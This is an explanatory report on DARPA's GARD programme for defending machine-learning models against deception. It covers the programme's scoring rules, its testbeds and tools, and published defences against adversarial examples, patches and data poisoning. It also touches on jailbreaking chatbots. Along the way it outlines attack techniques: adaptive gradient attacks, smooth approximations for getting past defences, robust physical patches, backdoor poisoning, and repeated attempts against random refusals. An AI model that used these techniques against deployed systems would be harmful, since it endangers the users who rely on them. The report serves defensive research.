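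Because scores would vary with the sample, DARPA asked for a distribution rather than a single average. It also wrote that each target must be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples, which can be read in two ways. Suppose the evaluator scores a defence on 100 random batches of images in Phase 1. On the strict reading, at least 90 batches must have a DFOM above 0.3. On the more literal reading, the 90th percentile of the scores must exceed 0.3, so a mediocre defence could pass with about ten good batches. The strict reading better fits DARPA's stated purpose of accounting for statistical variability.

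The formulas also leave out how the defended model performs when nobody attacks it, because N comes from the undefended model. Suppose one defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 65%, while another leaves it at 90%. If both reach 58% under attack, they get the same scores, though few customers would choose the first. This omission matters less as the targets rise. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so a model should be at least as accurate on ordinary images as it is under the best attack. In this example, a DFOM of 0.95 requires 86% accuracy under attack, so accuracy on ordinary images should be at least 86% too.

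DARPA planned to supplement the scores with other measures, including computing time, energy use, the number of queries an attacker needed, and the errors made by attack detectors. Detector errors are hard to include in an accuracy score. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Choi, Jha and colleagues, 2023), which had some GARD funding, studies models that may reject an input instead of labelling it. A car that rejects an altered sign and hands control to the driver may avoid a crash even though it has not read the sign. Counting every rejection as a mistake gives no credit for this caution, but counting every rejection as a success lets a model raise its score by refusing whenever it is in doubt. DARPA accepted detection as part of a defence but excluded projects that only did detection.

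### Why the strength of the attack matters

DARPA warned in the BAA that a weak attack could make a defence look better than it was. The warning concerned a simpler measure, N − M, which is the accuracy still missing with the defence in place. Suppose that a weak attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, and a weak defence raises it to 86%. Only four points are missing, which looks much better than the 32 points in the earlier example. But the DFOM is only 0.2, because the defence has recovered one of the five lost points.

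However, the DFOM does not help when an attack is strong against the undefended model and weak against the defended one. This can happen when a defence blurs images and the attacker does not know about the blur. Accuracy under attack might be 10% without the defence and 82% with it. Against the same 40% baseline, the DFOM is 0.9 and the DIBD is 2.4, so the defence passes Phase 2. An attacker who takes the blur into account might then reduce the defended model's accuracy to 18%. The DFOM falls to 0.1 and the DIBD to about 0.27, so the defence is much worse than the baseline.

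Comparison with a baseline such as adversarial training can unfairly favour new defences. Researchers had had time to look for weaknesses in adversarial training, and the standard attacks were the ones that worked best against it. A defence that nobody outside its team has seen is tested against attacks designed for other targets, so some of its advantage over the baseline may come from being new.

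### Published attacks only

GARD had this problem because DARPA's rules allowed only published attacks. The government would choose a set of attacks at the start and revise it before each round of tests, and the evaluation team would add others as they appeared. Research teams were not to develop new attacks to advance their own work.

DARPA had noted that designing attacks seemed easier than designing defences, so without the rule, teams under pressure to publish might have drifted towards attacks. Using published attacks also meant that every team faced the same ones and that outsiders could repeat the tests. Even an honest team that invented its own attacks might have concentrated on those its defence could stop.

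DARPA promised the GARD teams ample notice of the test scenarios, which gave them time to make their software work with the testbed. They could also use that time to tune their defences to a known list of attacks, though GARD was meant to produce defences that worked more broadly. Testing against many attacks and combinations of attacks would make such tuning harder, but not impossible.

The more serious conflict was with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Nobody can publish such an attack before the defence exists, so if the evaluators followed the rule strictly, a new defence would never face the most informative test. A library of attacks cannot fully replace designing one for each defence. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues talked to the researchers who had built the defences they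 examined, and obtained code and trained models. Doing the same for every GARD team would have taken skilled people and a lot of time before each review.

DARPA allowed the evaluation team to adapt published attacks to suit a scenario, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one or making it work without access to the model's weights. It did not say whether the team could also adapt an attack to a particular defence.

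The boundary between using an old attack and inventing a new one is not sharp. A common white-box method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. If the evaluator applies this calculation to the blur and the model together, the resulting pattern accounts for the blur, so the attack is adaptive even though the method is old.

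The method works poorly if the defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Rounding usually erases a tiny change, so the calculation finds no harmful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had published a workaround in 2018, in which the attacker applies the rounding as usual when running the model but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating which way to change the pixels. An evaluator could use this technique without breaking DARPA's rule. Someone would still have to notice which part of an unfamiliar defence was blocking the calculation and find a suitable approximation for it. The difficulty of GARD's tests therefore depended heavily on how much of this work the evaluators did.

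A mathematical guarantee of the kind Goldstein's team wanted avoids the problem, because it does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried. But it does not fit easily into DARPA's scores, because M is accuracy under a particular attack, while a proof gives a minimum accuracy under all permitted attacks. An evaluator could use that minimum as M, but a team with a proof might then score below a team whose defence had not yet been tested against an attack that would defeat it.

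DARPA does not seem to have enforced the ban on new attacks very strictly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), on physical attacks that people cannot easily see, acknowledges DARPA funding under GARD's solicitation number. *Witches' Brew* (2020) presents a new poisoning attack on large systems and credits GARD along with other DARPA funding. The acknowledgements do not show which money paid for which part of the work, and DARPA may have read the ban as covering only attacks a team made to test its own defence. Either way, once *Witches' Brew* was published, the evaluation team was free to add its attack to the testbed.

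## What tools and benchmarks did GARD leave, and who uses them?

In December 2021, DARPA announced that Armory, GARD's testbed, and three other products were available to the public. The evaluation team added the attack from *Witches' Brew* to Armory. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a set of photographs for testing defences against physical attacks. The fourth product is a set of exercises by Google Research on how to evaluate a defence.

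### How Armory tests a defence

An evaluation in Armory begins with a configuration file, a short text file that names a dataset, a model, an attack, a defence and the measures to record. Suppose a tester wants to know how well JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, protects a model that classifies aerial photographs. With components from Armory's *Scenarios*, a guide to the built-in tests, the file could specify:

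- *Dataset:* RESISC-45, which has 700 photographs of each of 45 kinds of scene. Armory sets aside 100 of each kind for the final test, or 4,500 photographs in all.
- *Model:* a neural network that its developers trained first on ImageNet and then on the aerial photographs.
- *Attack:* projected gradient descent, the common white-box method of making repeated small changes to every pixel.
- *Defence:* JPEG compression of each photograph before the model classifies it.
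- *Measures:* accuracy, both overall and for each kind of scene, the size of the attacker's changes, and the computing time that the attack and the defence need.

The tester starts the run with a single command. Armory opens a container (a self-contained software environment with fixed versions of the programs it needs), loads the components, runs the attack and saves the results. If accuracy is 90% on ordinary photographs, 10% under attack, and 50% under attack with compression as the defence, the defence has recovered half of the lost accuracy and its DFOM is 0.5.

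Another team can repeat the test from the same file, or replace only the compression with its own defence. The swap is easy because Two Six Technologies, the company that maintained Armory, wrote every attack and defence to fit ART's standard format. But the tester still has to make sure the attack accounts for the new defence.

Armory's built-in tests cover most of the situations that DARPA had listed in the BAA:

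| Task of the model | Test material | What the attacker does | Basic defence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label photographs | RESISC-45 and two simpler datasets | Changes pixels slightly | JPEG compression |
| Classify land from satellite data | Paired radar and optical images | Alters the data from only one of the two sensors | JPEG compression |
| Find objects | Overhead images, APRICOT, simulated streets | Adds a patch to the scene | JPEG compression |
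| Track pedestrians | Video with blank panels for patches | Fills the panels with a misleading pattern | Video or JPEG compression |
| Recognise actions | 13,320 videos of 101 actions | Adds flicker, or alters the edge of the frame | Video compression |
| Transcribe speech | Recorded speech | Causes errors or a chosen false transcript | MP3 compression |
| Identify speakers | Recorded speech | Evades recognition or impersonates someone | None listed |
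| Learn from poisoned data | Traffic signs, spoken commands, other images | Plants hidden triggers or causes chosen errors | Mostly filters that remove suspect examples |

For some tasks, counting mistakes is not enough. If an attacker removes the word "not" from the transcript of a ten-word order, the error rate is only 10%, but the transcript now means the opposite of the order. Armory therefore also measures whether the false transcript contradicts the original.

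For poisoning tests, the developers supplied two artificial defences as reference points. One removes training examples at random, and the other removes exactly the poisoned ones, which is possible only because the tester knows which examples are poisoned. A real filter that does little better than the random one has found few of the poisoned examples. The poisoning tests also record accuracy on ordinary data, which GARD's main scores did not include.

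The basic defences for images, sound and video are less useful as baselines. DARPA had suggested adversarial training, but most of Armory's scenarios instead come with some form of compression, which takes little compute and works with any model. Compression, like blurring, often fails against an adaptive attack, so a new defence can beat it and get a high DIBD but still be worse than adversarial training. The evaluators may have used stronger baselines in GARD's own reviews.

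### The toolbox, the photographs and the exercises

IBM began ART before GARD existed. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, version 1.0 extended the library from deep learning to older kinds of model, and from images to other data, including the tables in which businesses keep much of their information. ART covers the two threats that GARD dealt with, poisoning and evasion (altering the input at the time of use), and two others:

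- Extraction is the use of a model's answers to build a copy of it.
- Inference is the use of a model to learn something private about its training data, such as whether a particular patient's record was in it.

ART's defence tools clean inputs, carry out adversarial training, detect suspicious inputs, and calculate how large an input change a model can provably withstand.

It is hard to say how much of this GARD added. DARPA said in 2021 that the programme was contributing datasets and evaluation methods. Draper said universities had developed most of the algorithms that GARD supplied through ART, and told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, that GARD had "made it better". Several additions from the GARD years closely fit the programme's aims. NewReleases' *ART 1.6.0* lists a new poisoning attack, a patch attack that accounts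 for changes in perspective, and tools for "expectation over transformation". With that technique, an attacker designs a patch against many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions so that it still works when the camera moves. But ART had other contributors, and DARPA funded only part of the work, according to PyPI's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context) contains over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. Each patch is meant to make an object detector falsely report one of ten kinds of everyday object. Researchers who use the photographs can all run the same test without the slow work of printing patches and taking them outdoors.

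Nobody can change the patches in APRICOT's photographs, so they cannot serve as adaptive attacks on a new defence. The GARD teams therefore made a second collection, Dynamic APRICOT, whose photographs contain green panels instead of patches and come with measurements of the light. A tester can calculate a new patch for each defence and insert it into the picture so that it looks like a printed patch in the scene. This makes adaptive attacks possible, but the result is somewhat less realistic because the inserted patch has never been printed or photographed. Armory's street scenes use the same method.

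The Google Research exercises address the tendency of people who build defences to overestimate the range of attacks a defence will stop. They contain "test dummies", defences that represent popular ideas and that Google's researchers already knew to be broken. A learner has to find out why each one fails. This is useful practice because most researchers have more reason to look for faults in a rival's defence than in their own. Someone who has seen a popular idea fail may be more likely to check for the same fault before publishing.

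### Why DARPA gave the tools away

Draper argued for openness mainly by comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers publish their methods, invite others to break them, and trust the ones that survive. He wanted the same for defences against deception.

Machine-learning defences can be tested in public as ciphers are, but the tests can't prove as much. With a good cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search by brute force, so a cryptographer can say roughly how much security a longer key adds. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that machine learning had no equivalent and that practice was ahead of theory. There is better evidence for a defence that has survived several years of public attack than for a new one, but nobody can calculate how much longer it will last.

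He also had practical reasons. Defenders of conventional computer networks had been catching up with attackers for decades, and he wanted people to have defences for AI before large-scale attacks began. Companies also buy software across borders, and he said that if American software were safe but Canadian software had security holes, a product combining them would still be unsafe. He also thought that regulators and insurers could not set sensible rules for self-driving cars until somebody could measure how vulnerable the cars were and how much accuracy developers give up to make them less vulnerable.

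A free library of attacks can also help attackers. GARD's rules limited this risk, because the evaluators mostly collected attacks that other people had already published. A capable attacker could have reproduced those from the papers, while a small company that wanted to test its own product might not have had the staff to do so.

### What happened to the tools after GARD

DARPA's funding for GARD was due to end in 2024. Draper hoped an international community would then carry on the work, with IBM organising it for ART and Two Six for Armory. ART has come much closer to having such a community than Armory has.

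| Software | Latest release | Downloads in a month | Stars on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | July 2025 (as of June 2026) | 27,716 (June 2026) | About 6,000 |
| Armory, GARD version | No change to the code after January 2024 (as of September 2025) | 227 (2025) | 183 |
| Armory, later version | June 2024 (as of October 2025) | 61 (2025) | 18 |

Users of GitHub, the website where developers keep the code, can star projects that interest them. The ART figures come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which counts downloads, and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The Armory figures come from the *armory-testbed* and *armory-library* entries in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and from piwheels' *armory-library* page, which lists releases.

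Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. Many companies test their software automatically whenever a programmer changes it, and each test may download ART again. A project that runs 20 such tests a day produces about 600 downloads a month, so fewer than 50 such projects could account for ART's monthly total. The total could also come from thousands of people who each downloaded it a few times. In either case, ART was still in use two years after GARD's funding was due to end, and most downloads were of the newest version.

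Not all of this use is due to GARD. ART already had users before the programme, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts it through its AI and data branch. GARD probably improved ART's tools for testing physical attacks and poisoning, but download figures don't show how many people use them.

ART's developers were still adding features in 2025. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for recent models in a popular family of object detectors and a new way to score robustness. It also reports that the developers dropped two old software frameworks and the attacks that worked only with them. By June 2026, however, they had gone almost a year without another release. The newest version also has a security flaw that releasealert.dev lists as critical, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in a component for running ART on a particular system for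 managing machine-learning jobs, which many users may never need. When the component loads a model from a file, it does not block hidden instructions, so a malicious file could make the tester's computer run an attacker's program. This is a serious weakness in a testing tool because testers often have to open models that they did not build.

Armory attracted only a small community. By 2025, 27 people had contributed code to the GARD version and 13 had reported problems or requested features. Only Two Six staff could approve changes. The company now directs everyone outside GARD to the later version, which it rewrote as a library that programmers can add to their own software without containers.

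The rewritten version is easier to use but does less. Its developers say it specialises in evasion and that they plan to add poisoning, although the GARD version already had several poisoning tests. It also requires ART 1.15.1, an old release, so its users do not get ART's newer attacks and defences until Two Six updates that requirement. Draper had hoped that a new defence would spread quickly to everyone who used the same software, but this requirement delays the spread between two tools from the same programme.

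The difference in use may be due more to the tools' purposes than to their quality. A developer can use one attack from ART without adopting the rest of the library. The GARD version of Armory was designed for repeated, controlled comparisons between research teams, and few organisations outside a large research programme need those.

Neither tool supports language models well. Armory's built-in tests cover images, video and sound, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists images, tables, audio and video as examples of supported data. Some of the methods are hard to apply to language models. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by 1%, and an attack on a chatbot may consist of an ordinary-looking instruction. In slides for a US intelligence research programme on language models, Two Six Technologies (2023) presented Armory as a platform for testing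 robustness. But the company listed attacks on language models and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads) as "complementary" skills, apparently meaning ones it wanted a partner to bring.

### Use in the Defense Department

In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that DARPA had provided some of GARD's tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The department created CDAO in 2022 to speed up the adoption of AI. The department requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025.

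Turek's statement shows that CDAO had the tools, but not that anyone used them. Better evidence comes from the work CDAO and its contractors did with them. CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies testing software to the rest of the department. According to Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company's engineers copied the GARD version of Armory for JATIC in 2023 and changed it radically. They worked on a closed server while CDAO decided how to handle open-source software, and then planned to replace the public version with the new one. An Army contract for JATIC helped pay for the work. The library Two Six now offers to the public is therefore partly a product of the transition to CDAO.

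The amount of rewriting suggests that a research tool can be far from what its recipient needs. In a 2024 slide presentation, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, CDAO named inexperienced testers as one of its main problems and said it wanted people without machine-learning expertise to be able to do most of the job. GARD's teams had built Armory for specialists. CDAO listed ART and Armory among 11 tools in JATIC, most of which dealt with other needs, such as finding mislabelled data or writing reports. JATIC initially focused on models that classify images or detect objects, which suited GARD's tools well.

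IBM made a simpler version of ART for the same users, called HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). It contains a selection of ART's methods, with guides, examples and an application for people who write little code. It follows JATIC's common standards, so testers can combine it with the other tools. piwheels' *heart-library* lists 12 releases between April 2024 and July 2025, so IBM was still working on it after GARD's last planned year of funding began.

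A contract, a rewrite and regular releases are much stronger evidence of a transition than an announcement, but they do not show that testers found a weakness in a military system or that anyone fixed one. Neither CDAO's presentation nor the two companies' documentation names a system that anyone tested with Armory or HEART. The department has good reason to keep such results secret, because an opponent would learn from them how to attack. Public download figures may also leave out much of the military use, since CDAO offers JATIC's tools to government users through its own server.

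In July 2026, CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still listed JATIC among the office's programmes but did not name the individual tools. The department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. It said existing programmes would continue, according to the announcement carried in *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category* on Soldier Systems, a military equipment news site.

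## Did GARD produce defences that hold?

DARPA does not appear to have published how GARD's defences scored in the government evaluator's tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many teams met the targets for each phase, whether teams that missed them lost their funding, or how much worse a defence did when someone other than its inventors attacked it. The best public evidence is in the research papers GARD funded. Researchers usually test their own defences and have little reason to publish the ones that fail, so the published results are probably better than the government's scores.

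Some of these papers report experiments, which a better attack can overturn, and others contain proofs, which hold only under their stated assumptions.

### Robustness in theory

One basic question for the theory teams was whether a developer who has only ordinary examples can train a model that resists altered ones. Let U(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that the attacker may use, such as every image that differs from x by at most e in each pixel, and let y be the correct label. The robust error of a model h is the chance that a randomly drawn input has at least one version that h gets wrong:

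R(h) = Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)]

Ordinary error is the special case in which U(x) contains only x itself.

In ordinary learning, a developer can pick the model in a family that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data and expect it to do about as well on new data, if the family is not too flexible. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. Shortly before GARD's funding began, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that picking a model this way can fail when the goal is robustness.

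For any number m of training examples, they constructed a very simple family of models, with VC dimension at most 1, and 3m possible inputs. Every model labels all the unaltered inputs correctly, but an attacker can fool it by altering any of m of them. The real data include only 2m of the inputs, and one model in the family is robust on all of those. A developer who has seen m examples can't tell which of the other inputs matter, and so has to guess which model to choose. With probability at least 1/7, the chosen model has a robust error above 1/8.

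Voting avoids the problem because no two models in this family share a weak spot. If three of them vote, at least two are right about any altered input. Montasser and colleagues proved that some way of combining models works for every family with a finite VC dimension and for every attacker. But the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and they acknowledged that their method might not be practical.

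Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, used GARD funding to look for a method that developers could wrap around training software they already had. (PAC learning is the standard mathematical theory of learning from examples.) The core of their method has four steps:

1. List every altered version of every training example, each with the original's label.
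2. Run the ordinary training software on a sample from the list.
3. Reduce the weight of the versions that the resulting model gets right, so that the next sample contains more of its mistakes, and train another model.
4. After enough rounds, let all the models vote.

At least five ninths of the models then classify each version on the list correctly, so their vote is correct for every version. The full method repeats this inside a larger loop and limits the number of models that vote, which keeps the final model simple enough for its robustness to carry over to new data.

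The number of training examples needed does not depend on how many alterations the attacker can choose from, but the number of training runs does, growing roughly as (log m + log k)² for m examples and k possible alterations of each. The researchers also proved that, against some attackers, any method of this kind needs a number of runs that grows at least as fast as log k.

With 10,000 examples and an attacker who can choose from 1,000 stickers, the formula gives about 260 training runs, leaving out constant factors, which is feasible for a small model. If the attacker can instead make each of an image's 150,000 values slightly brighter or slightly darker, or leave it unchanged, the formula gives about 27 billion runs. Even the first step would be impossible, because the list would have 3^150,000 entries for each image.

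The proof also assumes that some model in the family is perfectly robust. The theory does not show whether any practical neural network meets that condition for photographs of streets. Montasser and colleagues noted that Bubeck and others had earlier found a problem that a computer can learn efficiently in the ordinary way but, under plausible assumptions, cannot learn robustly in reasonable time.

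This theory has continued to advance since GARD ended. In 2019 the three researchers had asked whether the number of examples needed could grow linearly rather than exponentially, and had suggested bagging, which trains models on random samples of the data and combines them. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reported that bagging achieves linear growth, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) followed a month later. This question about how many examples a learner needs took seven years to settle, much longer than GARD lasted, and a developer with plenty of data may still find that training takes too much computation.

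### Changes that escape a size limit

Adversarial training covers only one chosen measure of a change's size, so an attacker can switch to a different kind of change, such as slightly warping the image or shifting its colours. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, which also had GARD funding, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to cover all the changes that people can't see.

Nobody has a formula for what people can see, so the researchers used a neural network as a stand-in. They ran two images through the network and compared its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If φ(x) is the full list of activations for image x, after some rescaling, the distance between two images is

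d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

To check this measure, they showed people pairs of images, one after the other for a second each, and collected about 14,000 answers on whether the two were the same. With the best network they tried, the average distance for each type of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. They then did adversarial training as usual, but searched for damaging changes within a limit on d.

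The table gives the accuracy of five models on photographs from 100 of ImageNet's categories. The "any of five" column counts a photograph as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all five attacks: two with conventional size limits, one that exploits JPEG compression, one that warps the photograph, and one that recolours it.

| Training | No attack | Faint pattern | Warping | Recolouring | Any of five | Perceptual attack |
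|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against faint patterns (limit on the largest change to a pixel) | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against changes of limited total size | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

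The specialised models work well against the attack they were trained on but often very badly against the others. The model trained against warping was right on 65.3% of warped photographs but only 2.6% of those with a faint pattern. Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet the resulting model's accuracy against all of them together was more than twice that of the next best model. This is evidence of a broader defence, which is what DARPA had asked for.

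The defence did much worse in the last column, which shows its accuracy against an attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed to search directly for the most damaging image within the perceptual limit. They had trained the defence on a faster, less thorough version of this attack. The full version cut its accuracy to 2.4%, although people found the changes no easier to see than those made by the other attacks. The defence had generalised to several weaker attacks that were not used in training, but not to the strongest attack within the limit it was trained on.

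Applying GARD's formulas to these results gives perceptual training a DFOM of about 0.36 against the five attacks and, with the next best model as the baseline, a DIBD of 2.6. It passes both Phase 1 targets for images but falls well short of the Phase 2 target for DFOM. The perceptual attack defeats the defence almost completely, reducing its DFOM to 0.03. Yet its DIBD rises to 4.8, above the Phase 3 target of 3, because the baseline does even worse.

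The researchers deserve credit for publishing the attack alongside the defence. If they had stopped at the five existing attacks, the method would have looked much better.

### Patches in a scene

The perceptual limit doesn't cover visible patches, such as a sticker on a sign, because the attacker doesn't mind people seeing them. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) presents a GARD-funded defence that finds patches and blacks them out before the image reaches an object detector.

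A separate neural network, the segmenter, first marks each pixel it classifies as part of a patch. The researchers trained it on 55,000 images with patches designed to fool the object detector. Then they computed patches that the segmenter would miss and trained it on those too. This second stage needs no human labelling because the researchers placed each patch and know exactly where it is.

An attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of a patch, so a second step completes the shape. If the patch is a square s pixels wide, the software compares every square of that size in the image with the segmenter's marks. It blacks out any square that differs from the marks by no more than a set share of s² pixels. When the width is unknown, it repeats this for several widths. If the segmenter's marks are close enough to the true patch, the method is guaranteed to cover all of it.

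The guarantee holds only if the segmenter works reasonably well, and no proof shows how often an attacker can prevent that. The case for the whole defence therefore depends on experiments. The researchers tested it on 1,000 everyday photographs with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, labelling them correctly and avoiding false alarms.

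| Defence | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

If average precision is used in place of accuracy, Segment and Complete has a DFOM of 0.86 under the adaptive attack, above GARD's Phase 2 target of 0.7 but below its Phase 3 target of 0.95. It also leaves performance on ordinary images unchanged, whereas adversarial training lowers it by almost nine points.

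JPEG compression recovers 66% of the lost precision if the attacker ignores it, but 10% if the attacker takes it into account. With compression as the baseline, Segment and Complete would have a DIBD of 1.3 under the attack that ignores the defences, below the Phase 2 target of 2. Under adaptive attacks its DIBD would be 8.2, although its own precision hardly changes. GARD's rule that evaluators should use published attacks could therefore have made a good defence look mediocre, as well as making a bad one look good.

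The adaptive attack may still not have been strong enough. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that common measures of robustness can give good scores to defences that disrupt an attacker's calculations without making the model less vulnerable. Segment and Complete could disrupt them in this way, because it turns the segmenter's score for each pixel into a yes-or-no decision, which blocks the attacker's calculation. The researchers used an approximation to get round this step, and said the result was the strongest adaptive attack they had found.

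Their other tests are somewhat reassuring. The segmenter makes the same yes-or-no decisions before its second stage of training, and at that point the adaptive attack reduced the detector's score to 18.7, so the attack could evidently get past those decisions. The second stage of training raised the score to 40.5, and completing the shape raised it to 44.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a segmenter that is harder to fool, though an independent attacker with more time might do better than the defence's inventors did.

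There is less evidence that the defence works in the physical world. In 138 APRICOT photographs of six patches, it cut the number of times a patch produced the intended false detection from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The patches seldom worked even without a defence, probably because they had been designed to fool other detectors. The test also could not include patches redesigned to fool the segmenter.

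### Guarantees against poisoned data

GARD's most durable defences may be some of those against poisoning, because they come with a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) had introduced the basic method. A developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

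Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image of a stop sign, with 700 votes for "stop sign" and 300 for "speed limit". Each poisoned example an attacker adds can move at most one vote from the first group to the second. After 199 poisoned examples, the count is at worst 501 to 499, and the system still gives the right answer. The developer can therefore certify this image against 199 poisoned examples without knowing how the attacker makes them.

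However, each model is trained on very little data. If the training set has 50,000 images, each of the 1,000 models learns from 50. Splitting the data into fewer, larger parts would produce better models but a weaker guarantee, because each poisoned example could then change a larger share of the votes.

GARD helped fund an improvement called Finite Aggregation, which *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced. It splits the data into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them, so the models' training sets overlap. Each poisoned example now reaches several models, but there are more models in total, and two poisoned examples often reach some of the same ones. An attacker gains nothing by spoiling the same vote twice, so poisoning does less damage in the worst case.

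The benefit was modest. For a given number of poisoned examples, the share of test images guaranteed a correct answer rose by up to 3.05 percentage points for handwritten digits, 3.87 for small photographs and 4.77 for traffic signs. But no later attack can undo these gains if it stays within the number of poisoned examples the certificate allows.

That limit matters for models trained on data from the open web. An attacker who controls 0.1% of a million images can poison 1,000 of them, five times as many as the stop sign's classification in the example could withstand. The guarantee is more useful to an organisation that gathers its own data and worries about a few bad contributors.

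### Where the problem stands

Even the simplest version of the problem remained hard after GARD. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary model classified 94.8% of the images correctly without an attack and none under a faint-pattern attack. The best defence they tested against that attack raised accuracy under attack to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.9%.

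In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called robustness to small changes a "toy" problem, but said progress on it had been slow, often because researchers tested their defences poorly. They argued that work on large language models had made matters worse because the new problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

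Attacks on chatbots are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. In the image tests, the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and the attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. A computer can check both conditions. An attacker who wants a chatbot to help with something dangerous may type any text, and somebody has to judge whether the answer is actually harmful. Two evaluators with different standards of harm will report different success rates for the same attack on the same chatbot.

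The problem is also harder to solve because adversarial training depends on searching for attacks within a set limit, and there is no comparable limit on the ways a person can phrase a request. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse many known phrasings has little basis for predicting how it will respond to a new one.

Testing suffers too, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The 2023 paper on randomness concluded that it helps persistent attackers and hinders evaluators. If a defence stops 95% of attempts at random, an evaluator who makes one attempt for each of 100 requests will correctly report that it is about 95% effective. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at the same request has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

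GARD's guarantees do not transfer easily to this setting either. Training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs by vote is affordable for small image classifiers, but not for a developer who can barely afford to train one frontier model.

### Did the programme fail?

By the third phase, DARPA wanted defences that worked against broad classes of attack and recovered more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. GARD seems to have failed to meet that aim. Segment and Complete recovered 86% of the lost precision in its inventors' own test, but it defends only against patches. Perceptual training covers a wider range of changes, but it recovered 36% of the lost accuracy under existing attacks and 3% under the strongest one.

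These are a few papers from a programme with about 15 partners, so some of the unpublished results may have been better. They are unlikely to have included a general defence, because other researchers would have noticed one, and Rando and colleagues could hardly have called progress slow the year after GARD's funding was due to end. DARPA knew the risk from the start, and an agency that takes on high-risk research should expect some of it to fall short of its goals.

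A kinder reading is that GARD showed the trade-offs of making models robust and taught researchers to test for robustness properly. The evidence for the trade-offs is good. Perceptual training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16.5 percentage points, the certificates against poisoning require each model to learn from a fraction of the data, and the theory sets a minimum on the extra computation that one natural approach needs. Facts like these, though perhaps discouraging, can help a company decide whether to defend a model.

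GARD's contribution to better testing is harder to isolate. The papers on perceptual training and Segment and Complete both include attacks designed against their own defences. Many earlier researchers had failed to design such attacks well. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), some of whose contributors had GARD support, pointed out that the literature on poisoning lacked controlled comparisons. GARD also helped to fund *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which introduced a common benchmark for poisoning and backdoor attacks.

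The push for stricter tests began before GARD's work did. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out principles for rigorous evaluation in the same month that DARPA invited proposals for GARD. DARPA paid for part of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, but the paper's acknowledgements do not mention GARD. Researchers would probably have adopted stricter tests without the programme, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer shared tools.

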